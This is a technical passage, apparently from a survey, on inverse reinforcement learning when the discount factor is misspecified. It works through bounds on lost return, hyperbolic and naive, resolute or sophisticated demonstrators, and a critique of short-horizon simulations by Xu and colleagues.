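In the previous section's table, a reward of v for the detour's second step lowered the detour's advantage of 0.8 by (γ_L − γ_D) × v, so the preference reversed only when v exceeded 80. In general, reversing an advantage of m takes a delayed reward larger than m/|γ_L − γ_D|, along with a first-step reward of nearly the same size and the opposite sign to offset it. Both rewards must grow without limit as the error in γ approaches zero, so the theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors only because it places no bound on rewards.

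Longer delays lower the threshold. If v arrives after ten steps instead of one, the shift is (0.91¹⁰ − 0.90¹⁰) × v, or about 0.041v. A reward of about 20 is then enough to reverse the preference, compared with 80 in the original example.

People fairly often make choices that involve large offsetting rewards. Someone who trains for a profession gives up income now and earns more later, and the net benefit may be small compared with either amount. Suppose the first step of the detour is a training course that costs 70.2, and the second step pays 80. At γ_D = 0.90, the detour is worth −70.2 + 72 = 1.8, the same as in the original example. At 0.88, it is worth only 0.2, and the direct move is better. A small change in patience changes this person's best choice, so a rule that excluded such rewards as implausible would exclude some choices that people actually face.

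### What a limit on rewards would guarantee

Skalse and Abate do not work out how much limiting the offsetting terms would help, but a bound follows in a few steps from the definition of the Q-function. The bound applies to a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose temperature parameter the learner knows.

The demonstrator's choice frequencies reveal how far each action falls short of the best one in the same state. Call this shortfall A(s,a). It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Let V(s) be the value of state s to the demonstrator, under the true reward and γ_D. Up to S'-redistribution, the true reward is then

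R = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ_D V(s').

Any reward the learner can return must reproduce the same choices at γ_L, so it must have the form

R̂ = A(s,a) + V̂(s) − γ_L V̂(s').

A is the same in both, because the behaviour determines it. V̂, the shaping component of the inferred reward, is the value the learner assigns to each state, and the behaviour doesn't restrict it.

Now judge both rewards at γ_E. Along a trajectory, the V and V̂ terms cancel except for what the mismatch in discount factors leaves behind. Each step leaves (γ_E − γ_D)V(s') in the true reward and (γ_E − γ_L)V̂(s') in the inferred one. Suppose V differs by at most B between any two states, and V̂ by at most B̂. The discounted weights on future states add up to 1/(1−γ_E). When the inferred reward compares two policies, it can therefore get the difference between their returns wrong by at most

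(|γ_E − γ_D| × B + |γ_E − γ_L| × B̂) / (1 − γ_E).

Optimising the inferred reward at γ_E can lose at most this much true return. The bound shrinks smoothly to zero as the discount factors approach each other, so small errors in γ do limited harm as long as B and B̂ are limited.

When γ_E equals γ_D, only the second term remains, and the bound is |γ_L − γ_D|/(1−γ_D) times B̂. This fraction is the proportional error in the horizon. With γ_D = 0.90 and γ_L = 0.91, the horizons are 10 and 11.1 steps, and the loss is at most 10% of B̂. With 0.98 and 0.99, the horizons are 50 and 100 steps, and the same error of 0.01 in the discount factor can cause a loss of up to 50% of B̂. The bound is often loose. In the three-state environment, for example, the agent enters s₁ at most once, and the actual error is a tenth of the bound for γ_D = 0.90.

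The bound also qualifies the claim that neither restriction helps on its own. If γ_E equals γ_D, the true reward's B drops out of the bound, so limiting the reward the learner returns is enough. If γ_E equals γ_L, the learner's B̂ drops out, so limiting the true reward is enough. For any other value of γ_E, both limits are necessary. Skalse and Abate's claim about the learner's preferences still holds under their own definition, which also requires the learner to be accurate for a demonstrator who actually discounts at γ_L.

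A limit on lost return is weaker than a limit on the STARC distance, because the STARC distance divides by the strength of the demonstrator's preferences. If the demonstrator has only a slight preference between policies, the inferred reward can rank them in reverse order even though little return is lost.

### Whether ordinary learners stay within the limit

Many algorithms choose among rewards that fit by penalising large ones, a practice called regularisation. In the three-state example, the pair of rewards that satisfies u + 0.91v = 1.8 with the smallest u² + v² is about 0.98 for the first step and 0.90 for the second. At γ_E = 0.90, these rewards make the detour worth 1.79, so the error is under 0.01 and the ranking is correct. The extreme solutions in the previous section's table therefore matter little for a learner like this one, as long as its rewards are evaluated at the demonstrator's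 own discount factor.

Regularisation gives less protection when horizons are long, because small rewards can add up to large values. If every reward lies between −r and r, the values of two states can differ by as much as 2r/(1−γ_L). With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound on lost return is about 2.2r, roughly a ninth of the largest possible gap between two policies. With 0.98 and 0.99, the bound equals the largest possible gap, so it provides no guarantee.

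Limiting the reward functions to sparse ones can work better. Skalse and Abate give the example of functions that reward a single transition. Potential shaping changes the reward on every transition into or out of a state, so it normally turns a reward on one transition into rewards on several, and the proof of the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the direct move in the three-state environment is worth 0 and the only true reward is 2 for the last step. A learner with γ_L = 0.91 could return 1.98 for the last step alone, or 1.8 for the first step alone. Either reward favours the detour at every discount factor.

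But even this class doesn't guarantee success. The Boltzmann model recovers the exact policy ordering only if its error is equivalent to a wrong temperature, and Skalse and Abate show that this remains true within a restricted class. Their argument is about the transition function, but the same reasoning covers γ. For example, suppose a demonstrator is walking along a corridor towards a single prize and can step forward or wait at each point. The advantage of stepping forward shrinks with distance from the prize. Ten steps further back, it is 35% as large if γ is 0.90 and 60% as large if γ is 0.95. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.95, no prize value or temperature lets the learner match the demonstrator's choices at both points, so its answer depends on how it handles the misfit.

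Many applications use a more familiar restriction, that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but this does not protect against a wrong γ. It rules out S'-redistribution, and Skalse and Abate point out that it can make a learner robust to some errors in the transition function. However, the learner can still use a form of potential shaping. The shaping term γΦ(s') depends on the next state, but the learner can replace it with its average over the possible next states, which depends only on s and a. This combination of shaping and redistribution satisfies the restriction, and Φ can be as large as before.

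All of these restrictions also assume that the true reward belongs to the class, which the behaviour can't confirm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is hard to ensure. For example, the person who took the training course has true rewards of −70.2 and 80, but makes the same choices as someone with rewards of 0 and 2. A regularised learner with γ_L = 0.91 returns 0.98 and 0.90 for both people, and fits both perfectly. At γ_E = 0.88, it still values the course at 1.77 and recommends it over the direct move. This is a mistake for the first person, to whom the course is now worth only 0.2.

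### Planning with the learner's own discount factor

The simplest way to use an inferred reward is to let the learner plan with it in the same environment, using the discount factor it assumed during inference. The errors in the discount factor and the reward then cancel, as in the earlier examples, and every reward that fits works equally well.

A planner that takes the best action in each state does what a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does most often. This policy is also the best one under the demonstrator's true reward and discount factor, so a wrong γ_L doesn't make it any worse by the demonstrator's own standard.

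The theorem still covers the case γ_E = γ_L, because the STARC distance then compares the inferred reward with the true reward discounted at γ_L. Whether the two rewards disagree depends only on the size of the terms in the true reward, and reversing the preference in the example required true rewards of 91.8 and −100. Even then, the reversal matters only if 0.91 is the right discount factor for judging the demonstrator's interests. It is hard to see why it would be if the learner adopted 0.91 as a guess about the demonstrator's patience. This part of the theorem seems to matter little in practice for a machine that only has to repeat a task under the conditions in which it learned it.

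Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with the correct γ has no guarantee once the transition function differs, however slightly, from the one in training. In their example, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal move. An observer on the slippery floor can't tell these rewards apart, but on a dry floor every attempt to move right succeeds, and the two rewards favour opposite directions.

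Something similar can happen to the person taking the training course. Suppose there is now a 2% chance that employers won't recognise the qualification, in which case the later payment never arrives. At γ_D = 0.90, the course is worth −70.2 + 0.98 × 72, or about 0.36, and the person should choose the direct move. The regularised learner, still planning at 0.91, values the course at 1.78 and recommends it. A learner with the correct discount factor would make the same mistake, because it can't infer the sizes of the two payments from the original choices.

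The guarantee also no longer holds if γ_E differs from γ_D, even when γ_L and γ_D are equal. If the rewards are bounded, though, the error shrinks as γ_E approaches γ_D. An adviser who takes a slightly longer view than the client may therefore get reasonable results from a regularised reward, provided the client's own rewards are modest, but the risk increases with the size of the change.

People may also want to read the inferred reward as a statement of what the demonstrator values, without planning with it. Good predictions do little to show that this reading is correct. For example, a learner might return a reward of 1.8 for the first step of the detour and 0 for the second. This makes V̂ zero in every state the agent can move to, so the detour is worth 1.8 at any discount factor, and no error in γ_L can affect the result when someone judges it at γ_D. The reward is excellent by the standard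 of lost return, but it describes a demonstrator who likes setting off towards s₁ and gets nothing from finishing the journey, when the demonstrator in fact cares only about finishing.

### A bias that remains when only one reward fits

In the failures above, several rewards fit the same behaviour. A wrong discount factor also distorts the inferred reward when only one fits. In the first example, the learner inferred a late reward of 1.01 instead of 1.2. This distortion grows with the reward's delay.

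Suppose a demonstrator with γ_D = 0.90 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize of 2.87 in ten steps, since 0.90¹⁰ × 2.87 is about 1. The learner is given the value of the immediate reward and has to infer only the value of the prize, v. If it assumes γ_L = 0.95, it solves 0.95¹⁰ × v = 1 and gets about 1.67. This solution is unique, but it is only 58% of the prize's true value.

In general, the learner multiplies the true value of a prize n steps away by

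(γ_D/γ_L)ⁿ.

The table shows this factor for a demonstrator with γ_D = 0.90.

| Delay in steps | γ_L = 0.85 | γ_L = 0.91 | γ_L = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 3.14 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 17.4 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

For any fixed delay, the factor approaches 1 as the error in γ shrinks, so this bias is better behaved than the failures in the theorem. But the bias compounds with delay. The inferred value falls to half after 63 steps with γ_L = 0.91, and after 13 steps with γ_L = 0.95.

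If every prize were equally far away and the learner had to infer all the rewards, the factor would rescale them all equally and do no harm. When the distances differ, it changes the prizes' relative values. Suppose the same demonstrator also cares about a second prize worth 5, twenty steps away. The learner with γ_L = 0.95 infers 1.67 for the nearer prize and 1.70 for the further one, so the two appear about equally important, although the demonstrator cares almost twice as much about the second. Overestimating a person's patience leads to underestimating how much they care about long-term goals, and underestimating it has the opposite effect.

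As before, the bias does no harm as long as the learner plans at 0.95 and the prize stays ten steps away. But at the demonstrator's discount factor, the inferred prize is worth only 0.58, so an adviser using that estimate would tell the demonstrator to accept an immediate 0.6 instead of waiting for the actual prize, which is worth 1.

A preference for sparse rewards can't correct this, since the true reward is already about as sparse as possible and only one value of the prize fits the behaviour. The learner would need a better estimate of γ_D.

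## Demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

A better estimate of γ_D helps only if the demonstrator has a single γ_D. Many behavioural scientists think hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. It gives a reward delayed by t steps the weight

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where k is a positive number and a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the eleventh reduces it by only a twelfth.

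### How preferences reverse

Suppose a demonstrator with k = 1 can have 10 now or 15 one step later. The later reward is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 at step 10 and 15 at step 11, the values are 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so it prefers the 15. But if it can still change its choice at step 10, it will take the 10, because it then faces the original choice. Its preference switches when the smaller reward is one step away, where both rewards are worth 5.

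An exponential learner that knows the two rewards needs 10 > 15γ to explain the first choice, so γ must be below 2/3. To explain the second, it needs 15γ¹¹ > 10γ¹⁰, so γ must be above 2/3, and no single γ fits both. Inferring the rewards as well doesn't help, because delaying both by ten steps multiplies their values by γ¹⁰ and can't change which is larger. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives an example with money, where a hyperbolic agent takes $1 over $1.10 today but makes the opposite choice 365 steps ahead.

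The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting rules out such preference reversals. These reversals can also arise without hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as a compromise between two systems with different discount rates. Only the more patient system matters for rewards in the far future, so the compromise can change as rewards come closer.

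### Three ways to act on changing preferences

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent with k = 1 that can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home. Once it has the membership, it can exercise (reward −16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (reward 30), or go home without exercising. Going home always gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

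At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The best policy therefore depends on when the agent evaluates it, and Skalse and Abate define three ways to handle this.

Their definitions use V^{π,n}(ξ), the expected value of following policy π after the history ξ, where the next reward has weight d(n), the one after it has weight d(n+1), and so on. The history ξ is the sequence of states and actions so far, and |ξ| is its number of steps.

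- A resolute agent keeps to its first plan. Formally, π is resolute if no policy π' and history ξ satisfy V^{π',|ξ|}(ξ) > V^{π,|ξ|}(ξ). In the gym example, the agent buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes that it will stick to it. After any history ξ, it takes only actions that some policy maximising V^{π,0}(ξ) would take. It buys the membership and then goes home.
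- A sophisticated agent anticipates what it will later do. After any history ξ, it takes only actions that maximise Q^{π,0}(ξ,a), the value of taking a now and following its own policy π afterwards. It goes home without buying the membership.

Economists had already distinguished naive from sophisticated agents, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) used that distinction to infer preferences. Under exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality.

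Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist in every episodic environment, meaning one that always ends within a fixed number of steps. They need a restriction like this because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value.

A resolute agent may also need to keep track of time. Suppose it reaches a state where it can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts there, it compares 2 with 1.5 and takes the 2. If it arrives after two steps, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Naive and sophisticated agents can choose using only the current state. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk*, an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked the need for policies that depend on time.

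To allow for mistakes, Skalse and Abate put each kind of planning into the Boltzmann formula in place of Q⋆. The naive version uses

Q^N(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + max_π V^{π,1}(S')],

which assumes that the agent will follow today's best plan from the next step on. The resolute version, Q^R, weights rewards by their distance from the start. The printed formula omits the weight d(t) on the immediate reward. In the gym example, this would make exercising worth −16 + 10 = −6 instead of −8 + 10 = 2, and the resolute agent would go home.

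The sophisticated version, Q^S, assumes that the agent will later split ties evenly. Without a rule for ties, Q^S would not be unique. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later is indifferent. One step before that choice, it values the two rewards at 1/2 and 2/3, so Q^S at that earlier step depends on how the agent will break the tie.

With β = 1, a Boltzmann-naive agent buys the membership 73% of the time and a Boltzmann-sophisticated agent 27% of the time. Once they have it, each exercises 27% of the time.

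### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

Suppose the learner knows the discount function, the temperature and how the demonstrator plans. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any episodic environment, two rewards R₁ and R₂ give the same Boltzmann-naive policy if and only if some function Φ satisfies

Q^N₂(s,a) = Q^N₁(s,a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action. They call this naive potential shaping. The same holds for Boltzmann-sophisticated policies, with Q^S in place of Q^N. The proof is short, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state. They also prove that every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward, which one can construct by working backwards from the end of the episode.

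In the gym example, let Φ be 30 in the state the agent reaches after exercising, and 0 elsewhere. The reward for enjoying the benefits then falls from 30 to 0. Exercising must still be worth −1 to an agent that already has the membership, so the immediate reward for exercising rises from −16 to −1.

This also changes the naive agent's plan at the start. It used to expect a value of −8 + 10 = 2 from exercising after buying the membership. Exercising is now worth −1/2, so the agent plans to go home instead, which is worth 0. To keep the value of buying at 1, the reward for buying must rise from −1 to 1.

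The rewards for buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits are now 1, −1 and 0 instead of −1, −16 and 30, and the naive agent makes every choice with the same probability as before. With the original rewards, the agent wants the benefits of exercise but fails to follow through, whereas with the new ones it likes buying memberships and gets nothing from exercise.

Ordinary potential shaping with the same Φ would leave the reward for buying unchanged. With naive planning, the change can spread further back, and Skalse and Abate note that no simple formula gives the new reward. For a sophisticated agent, the reward for buying would stay at −1 in this example, because the agent already expected to go home.

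Skalse and Abate leave open exactly how ambiguous the reward is for resolute agents. Q^R depends on time but the reward cannot, so some shifts in Q^R that would leave the behaviour unchanged may not correspond to any reward.

### Why the best policy remains unknown

A learner with the correct model of a Boltzmann-rational exponential demonstrator recovers the right policy ordering if γ_E equals γ_D. A hyperbolic demonstrator has no γ_D to match, and the remaining ambiguity can affect decisions. At γ_E = 0.9, the best option under the original gym rewards is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. Under the alternative rewards, the best option is to buy the membership and go home. So even an adviser who knew exactly how this naive agent discounts and plans couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it should exercise.

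Even if we evaluate plans from the start with the agent's own discount function, the best plan still depends on which rewards we use. A resolute agent with k = 1 would exercise under the original rewards and go home under the alternative ones.

Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator with discount function d₁ that follows any of the three Boltzmann models, in any episodic environment where some action affects the chance of reaching a non-terminal state. They prove that if d₁(1) ≠ γ, then for every reward R₁ there is a reward R₂ that makes the demonstrator behave the same way but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. For a hyperbolic demonstrator, d₁(1) = 1/(1+k). They also show that if d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), R₂ can be chosen so that the two rewards produce different behaviour under any of the three models with discount function d₂.

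For naive and sophisticated agents, the proof changes the reward in a way similar to potential shaping. A state is controllable if some action makes it more or less likely. The proof uses a controllable state s_c that the agent can't reach from any other controllable state. Such a state must exist because an agent in an episodic environment never returns to a state it has left. The proof then adds x to the reward for every transition into s_c and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for every transition out of it.

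An agent about to enter s_c gains x now and loses x/d₁(1) one step later. It values that loss today at x, so the gain and loss cancel. Inside s_c, every action incurs the same loss, so the agent's choice doesn't change, and nothing changes after it leaves. In earlier states, the gain and loss may not cancel, but no action there affects the chance of moving to a state that leads to s_c. The remainder is therefore the same for every action, and the agent behaves as before.

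Someone who discounts exponentially with γ instead counts a net change of

x − γx/d₁(1)

when entering s_c. This is not zero if γ ≠ d₁(1), so a large enough x, positive or negative, changes the best policy.

In the gym example, s_c is the state after buying the membership. With x = 12, the rewards become 11 for buying, −40 for exercising, −24 for going home after buying, and 30 for enjoying the benefits. For the agent in s_c, exercising is worth −40 + 15 = −25 and going home is worth −24, so going home is still better by 1. At the start, a naive agent values buying at 11 − 20 + 10 = 1 and a sophisticated one values it at 11 − 12 = −1, both as before. But at γ_E = 0.9, buying and exercising is worth 11 − 36 + 24.3 = −0.7, and the best option is to go home immediately.

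An x of only 12 was enough for this, because the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is large. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects less here than it does against a small error in γ.

Choosing γ_E = 0.5 would make the exponential and hyperbolic weights equal at a delay of one step, but not at longer delays. At two steps, the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. Adding 1 to an immediate reward and 3 to an alternative two steps away doesn't affect this demonstrator's choice between them, because both discounted values rise by 1. With exponential discounting at γ_E = 0.5, the first rises by 1 and the second by only 0.75.

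Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove a companion theorem. If the demonstrator's discount function differs from γᵗ at any delay up to the number of states minus one, then in at least one episodic environment every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at γ. They prove the same for a second model with discount function d₂, if d₁ and d₂ differ at any of these delays.

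The theorem based on d₁(1) needs a qualification for hyperbolic resolute agents, because the cancellation in its proof works only if the agent enters s_c on the first step. Suppose the gym membership is automatic, so the only choice is whether to exercise at step 1. A resolute agent with k = 1 weights exercising by 1/2 and the benefits by 1/3, the same ratio as exponential discounting with γ = 2/3. Its behaviour therefore determines the best policy at γ = 2/3, even though d₁(1) is 1/2.

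A further result in Skalse and Abate's appendix partly justifies letting an exponential judge decide what is best for a hyperbolic agent. If one policy earns more total undiscounted reward than another, a hyperbolic agent that compares them from far enough in advance will prefer it, and so will an exponential judge with γ close enough to 1. Such a judge therefore agrees with the preferences the agent has well in advance. Whether those preferences should count for more than the ones it has at the gym door is an ethical question that we can't settle by observing its behaviour.

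### Ambiguity and error

The learner has had the right model so far, but one with the wrong model can rule out the true reward altogether. Suppose it assumes exponential discounting, observes the naive gym-goer, and knows β and that going home is worth 0. From the choices at the gym, it infers that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. It concludes that someone who buys a membership expects to go home, and so must be buying for the sake of the purchase itself. It infers a reward of 1 for buying, whatever γ_L it assumes, although the true reward is −1.

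A learner that has the correct k but wrongly assumes the agent is sophisticated makes the same mistake. If the agent is sophisticated and the learner assumes it is naive, the error can go the other way. If the learner is given the true rewards of −16 and 30 for the later steps, it infers −3 for buying instead of −1, because a naive agent would be turning down a plan that it expects to carry out.

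The correct naive model allows a reward of either −1 or 1 for buying. More data of the same kind can't settle which is right, but other evidence might, such as whether the person says they enjoy buying memberships. The exponential learner has ruled out −1, so it would have to change its model before it could accept that value.

A good fit wouldn't rule out this error. If rewards are unrestricted, an exponential Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that depends only on the current state and gives every action a nonzero probability. The choices between 10 and 15 showed that the model was wrong only because the same two rewards appeared in both choices. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce these errors.

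### Whether the exponential theorem has a counterpart

In their 2024 conference paper, Skalse and Abate asked whether a result like their theorem on a wrong γ holds for hyperbolic agents. The 2025 paper covers learners with the correct model and lists a wrong discount function as future work. No later proof is known.

The paper's existing arguments establish much of a similar result for demonstrators who do not discount exponentially, at least for naive and sophisticated ones in episodic environments. The change to the rewards around s_c can use any x. If γ_E differs from 1/(1+k), a large positive x and a large negative x produce nearly opposite policy orderings at γ_E, but the demonstrator behaves identically in both cases. The triangle-inequality argument from the exponential case then shows that no learner can guarantee a STARC distance below about 0.5, whether its model of the demonstrator's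 discounting is exponential or correct.

If γ_E equals 1/(1+k) but an exponential learner assumes a different γ_L, the learner is not ε-robust because, as noted earlier, its model treats some rewards as equivalent even though they rank policies in opposite orders at γ_E.

In the remaining case, γ_L and γ_E both equal 1/(1+k), and the answer may depend on the environment. In the gym example, both would be 0.5. The learner would still infer a reward of 1 for buying and recommend the membership, although going home immediately is better under the true rewards with a discount factor of 0.5. This is only one example, but it shows that matching the demonstrator's discounting over the first step is not always enough.

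## Simulations in which the learner uses the wrong horizon

The results so far assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy, but in practice it sees only a sample of the demonstrator's choices. If the sample is small, a learner that assumes too short a horizon can imitate the demonstrator better than one that assumes the true horizon. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) reports this result from simulations and proposes an explanation. The explanation has serious gaps, but the simulation results don't depend on it.

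### A bound with two sources of error

In their analysis, the demonstrator always takes the best action under its true reward and γ_D. The learner sees N of its choices, infers a reward using γ_L, and then plans with that reward and the same γ_L. The loss is the return that the learner's policy gives up, judged by the true reward and γ_D, in the state where it does worst. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Xu and colleagues argue, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

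2R_max/(1−γ_L)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/2N) + R_max × (γ_D − γ_L)/((1−γ_D)(1−γ_L)).

Here |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ_L for at least one reward in a class described below. The term with the square root is the error from limited data, which shrinks as N grows and increases with γ_L. The other term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's, which falls to zero as γ_L approaches γ_D. The total should therefore be lowest at some γ_L below γ_D.

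The planning term in the bound is the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1−γ_D) − 1/(1−γ_L), times R_max. With γ_D = 0.99 and γ_L = 0.90, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so this term is 90R_max. No policy can lose more than 100R_max, the largest possible return, so even with unlimited data the bound only limits the learner's loss to 90% of that maximum.

The error from scarce data is also large. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, the learner would need about 1,400 observed choices before the whole bound at γ_L = 0.90 fell below 100R_max, even if |Π| were 1. The derivation assumes that the observations come from random states, so by then the learner has almost certainly seen every state, and one observation per state is enough to know what this kind of demonstrator does there.

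In fact, the bound favours a shorter horizon only when it guarantees very little. Let H_D and H_L be the two horizons, and σ the square root in the formula. In units of R_max, the bound is

2σH_L² + H_D − H_L.

If the number of candidate policies stays fixed and 1/(4σ) is shorter than H_D, the bound is smallest at H_L = 1/(4σ). It then equals H_D − H_L/2, so it still allows the learner to lose more than half of H_D, the largest possible return. The bound may indicate in which direction to adjust γ_L, but it doesn't predict how much the learner will lose.

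### Whether a longer horizon allows more policies

Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a short horizon to overfitting. They argue that more policies become optimal for some reward as γ_L rises, so the learner has more ways to fit a small sample while being wrong elsewhere. They claim that the set of candidate policies has only one member at γ_L = 0 and never shrinks as γ_L rises. As γ_L approaches 1, the set can reach at least (|A|−1)^(|S|−1) × |S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions, or about 10⁹¹ policies with 100 states and nine actions.

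The claim about γ_L = 0 doesn't follow from their definition. The class contains every reward under which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. Only immediate rewards matter at γ_L = 0, so each of these rewards has exactly one optimal policy. But the count includes every policy that is optimal for some reward in the class, and the best action can differ between rewards. In the canteen from the first section, soup is the best dish under one reward and stew is the best under another. Any policy that picks one action per state is optimal for some reward in the class, so the count is |A|^|S|. It is 1 only if the class fixes which action has the highest immediate reward in each state.

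Even with that restriction, the set of candidate policies stays the same as γ_L rises from just above 0 towards 1. Xu and colleagues show that it never shrinks by taking a reward function that makes a policy optimal at one discount factor and adjusting it so that the same policy is optimal at a higher one. The same adjustment works in the other direction, so the set doesn't grow either. Suppose the direct move in the three-state example has a reward of 1 and the detour has rewards of 0 and then 2. At γ_L = 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8 and is the best choice. A learner with γ_L = 0.1 can explain the same choice with a late reward of 18, since 0.1 × 18 is also 1.8. The direct move still has the higher immediate reward, so the new reward function is in the class too.

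In every environment, a change in the reward can compensate for the wrong discount factor. If V(s) is the value of state s at a discount factor γ', adding V(s) × (γ' − γ)/γ to the reward of every action in s makes the policies that were optimal at γ' optimal at γ. Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the action with the highest immediate reward doesn't change. A short-sighted learner can therefore explain patient behaviour as well as a far-sighted one, but it must infer larger late rewards.

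A cap on rewards wouldn't change this, because the learner could scale them all down. But a short horizon rules out some policies if rewards are capped and the best action must beat the others by a minimum amount. One of the two learners in the experiments is restricted in this way, so a version of the overfitting argument may apply to it.

The derivation of the error from scarce data also has problems. One step assumes that, for any γ_L, some reward that fits the observed behaviour differs from the true reward only where the learner has mistaken the demonstrator's action. But suppose that γ_D is 0.9 and the late reward is 1.2, so the demonstrator takes the detour. At γ_L = 0.8, the true reward makes the direct move better, so it doesn't fit the behaviour even if the learner has observed every choice correctly. The algebra behind this step also inverts a matrix that isn't square.

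A later step in the appendix derives an error that grows in proportion to √N, whereas in the main text the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The appendix's version would make the bound worse with more data. Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that large errors become less likely as N grows, but at a fixed probability δ the bound still grows.

### What happened in the gridworlds

The simulations used four tasks, each with ten randomly generated environments. In each environment, the agent moves around a grid, with nine actions in each cell and a 10% chance of moving at random. Two tasks are "gridworlds", with a reward of 1 at goal cells and 0 elsewhere. The simpler has 100 cells and four goals, and the harder has 225 cells and six goals. The other two are "objectworlds", which have 100 cells and ten coloured objects. In one, a cell with an object has a reward of 3 or 1, depending on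 the object's colour. In the other, each cell has a reward of 1, −1 or 0, depending on how close it is to objects of each colour.

Xu and colleagues tested two learners. The linear-programming learner observes demonstrators with γ_D = 0.99. It adapts Ng and Russell's 2000 method and looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. The original method also penalises large rewards. Xu and colleagues removed this penalty to isolate the effect of the horizon, so their results may not apply to learners that keep it.

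The other learner uses maximum entropy and looks for a reward that reproduces how often the demonstrator visits cells with particular features. It has a fixed planning horizon instead of a discount factor, and the true horizon is 20 steps.

Each learner's error count was the number of states in which its policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's. In all four tasks, and at every amount of data, a horizon shorter than the true one gave the lowest error count. With little data, the count first fell as γ_L rose, then climbed sharply. With plenty of data, the linear-programming learner made few errors at low values of γ_L and more at high ones. It can give each cell its own reward, so it can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour one step at a time without looking far ahead. The maximum-entropy learner's reward had to be a weighted sum of a cell's features, so it could not do this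 and still did poorly with very short horizons. Xu and colleagues report the error counts only as curves.

The best γ_L started high, fell sharply as the learner saw more choices, and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very little data needs a long horizon to extrapolate from the states it has seen to those nearby. With more data, extrapolation matters less and overfitting matters more, until there is enough data to make overfitting unlikely. The bound predicts only the final rise, since 1/(4σ) increases steadily with N.

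In practice, a learner wouldn't know the demonstrator's action in every state, so it couldn't choose γ_L by counting errors across all states. Xu and colleagues therefore tried cross-validation. They split the observed choices into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and drew 20 values of γ_L at random between 0 and 0.99. For each value, they inferred a reward from the training choices and counted errors on the validation choices. The γ_L with the fewest validation errors gave policies that made fewer errors than those learned with the true γ_D, and that were almost as good as those from a γ_L chosen using the demonstrator's action in every state.

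Two features of the design limit what these results show. The search never tried a γ_L above 0.99, so it could show that a shorter horizon beats the true one, but not whether a longer one would too. The maximum-entropy learner also received different data at each horizon, because Xu and colleagues kept the total number of observed steps roughly constant and matched trajectory length to the assumed horizon. With 100 steps, a learner with a 20-step horizon received five trajectories, while one with a 5-step horizon received twenty. Each trajectory began in a random cell, so the short-horizon learner probably received a more varied sample, which may explain some of its advantage.

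### The right actions from the wrong reward

These results are consistent with the theorem that any error in γ_L can be harmful. The theorem concerns the distance between the inferred and true rewards, while Xu and colleagues count how often the learner's actions match the demonstrator's. Their learner also plans in the same environment and with the same discount factor that it used for inference, so errors in the discount factor and the reward can cancel.

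If γ_D = 0.99 and γ_L = 0.90, a learner that is given the immediate rewards overestimates a prize ten steps away by a factor of about 2.6, and one twenty steps away by about 6.7. It still makes the same choices as the demonstrator when it plans with γ_L, so its error count is zero.

Cross-validation can't detect this distortion, because the validation choices come from the same demonstrator in the same environment. It finds the γ_L that predicts actions best, which need not be the one that gives the most accurate reward. Xu and colleagues describe their results as evidence about the quality of the learned reward, but they never compare that reward with the true one. Their experiments support using a shorter horizon to imitate a demonstrator from a small sample, but they don't show that it helps with value learning.

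### Demonstrators who look less far ahead than the learner assumes

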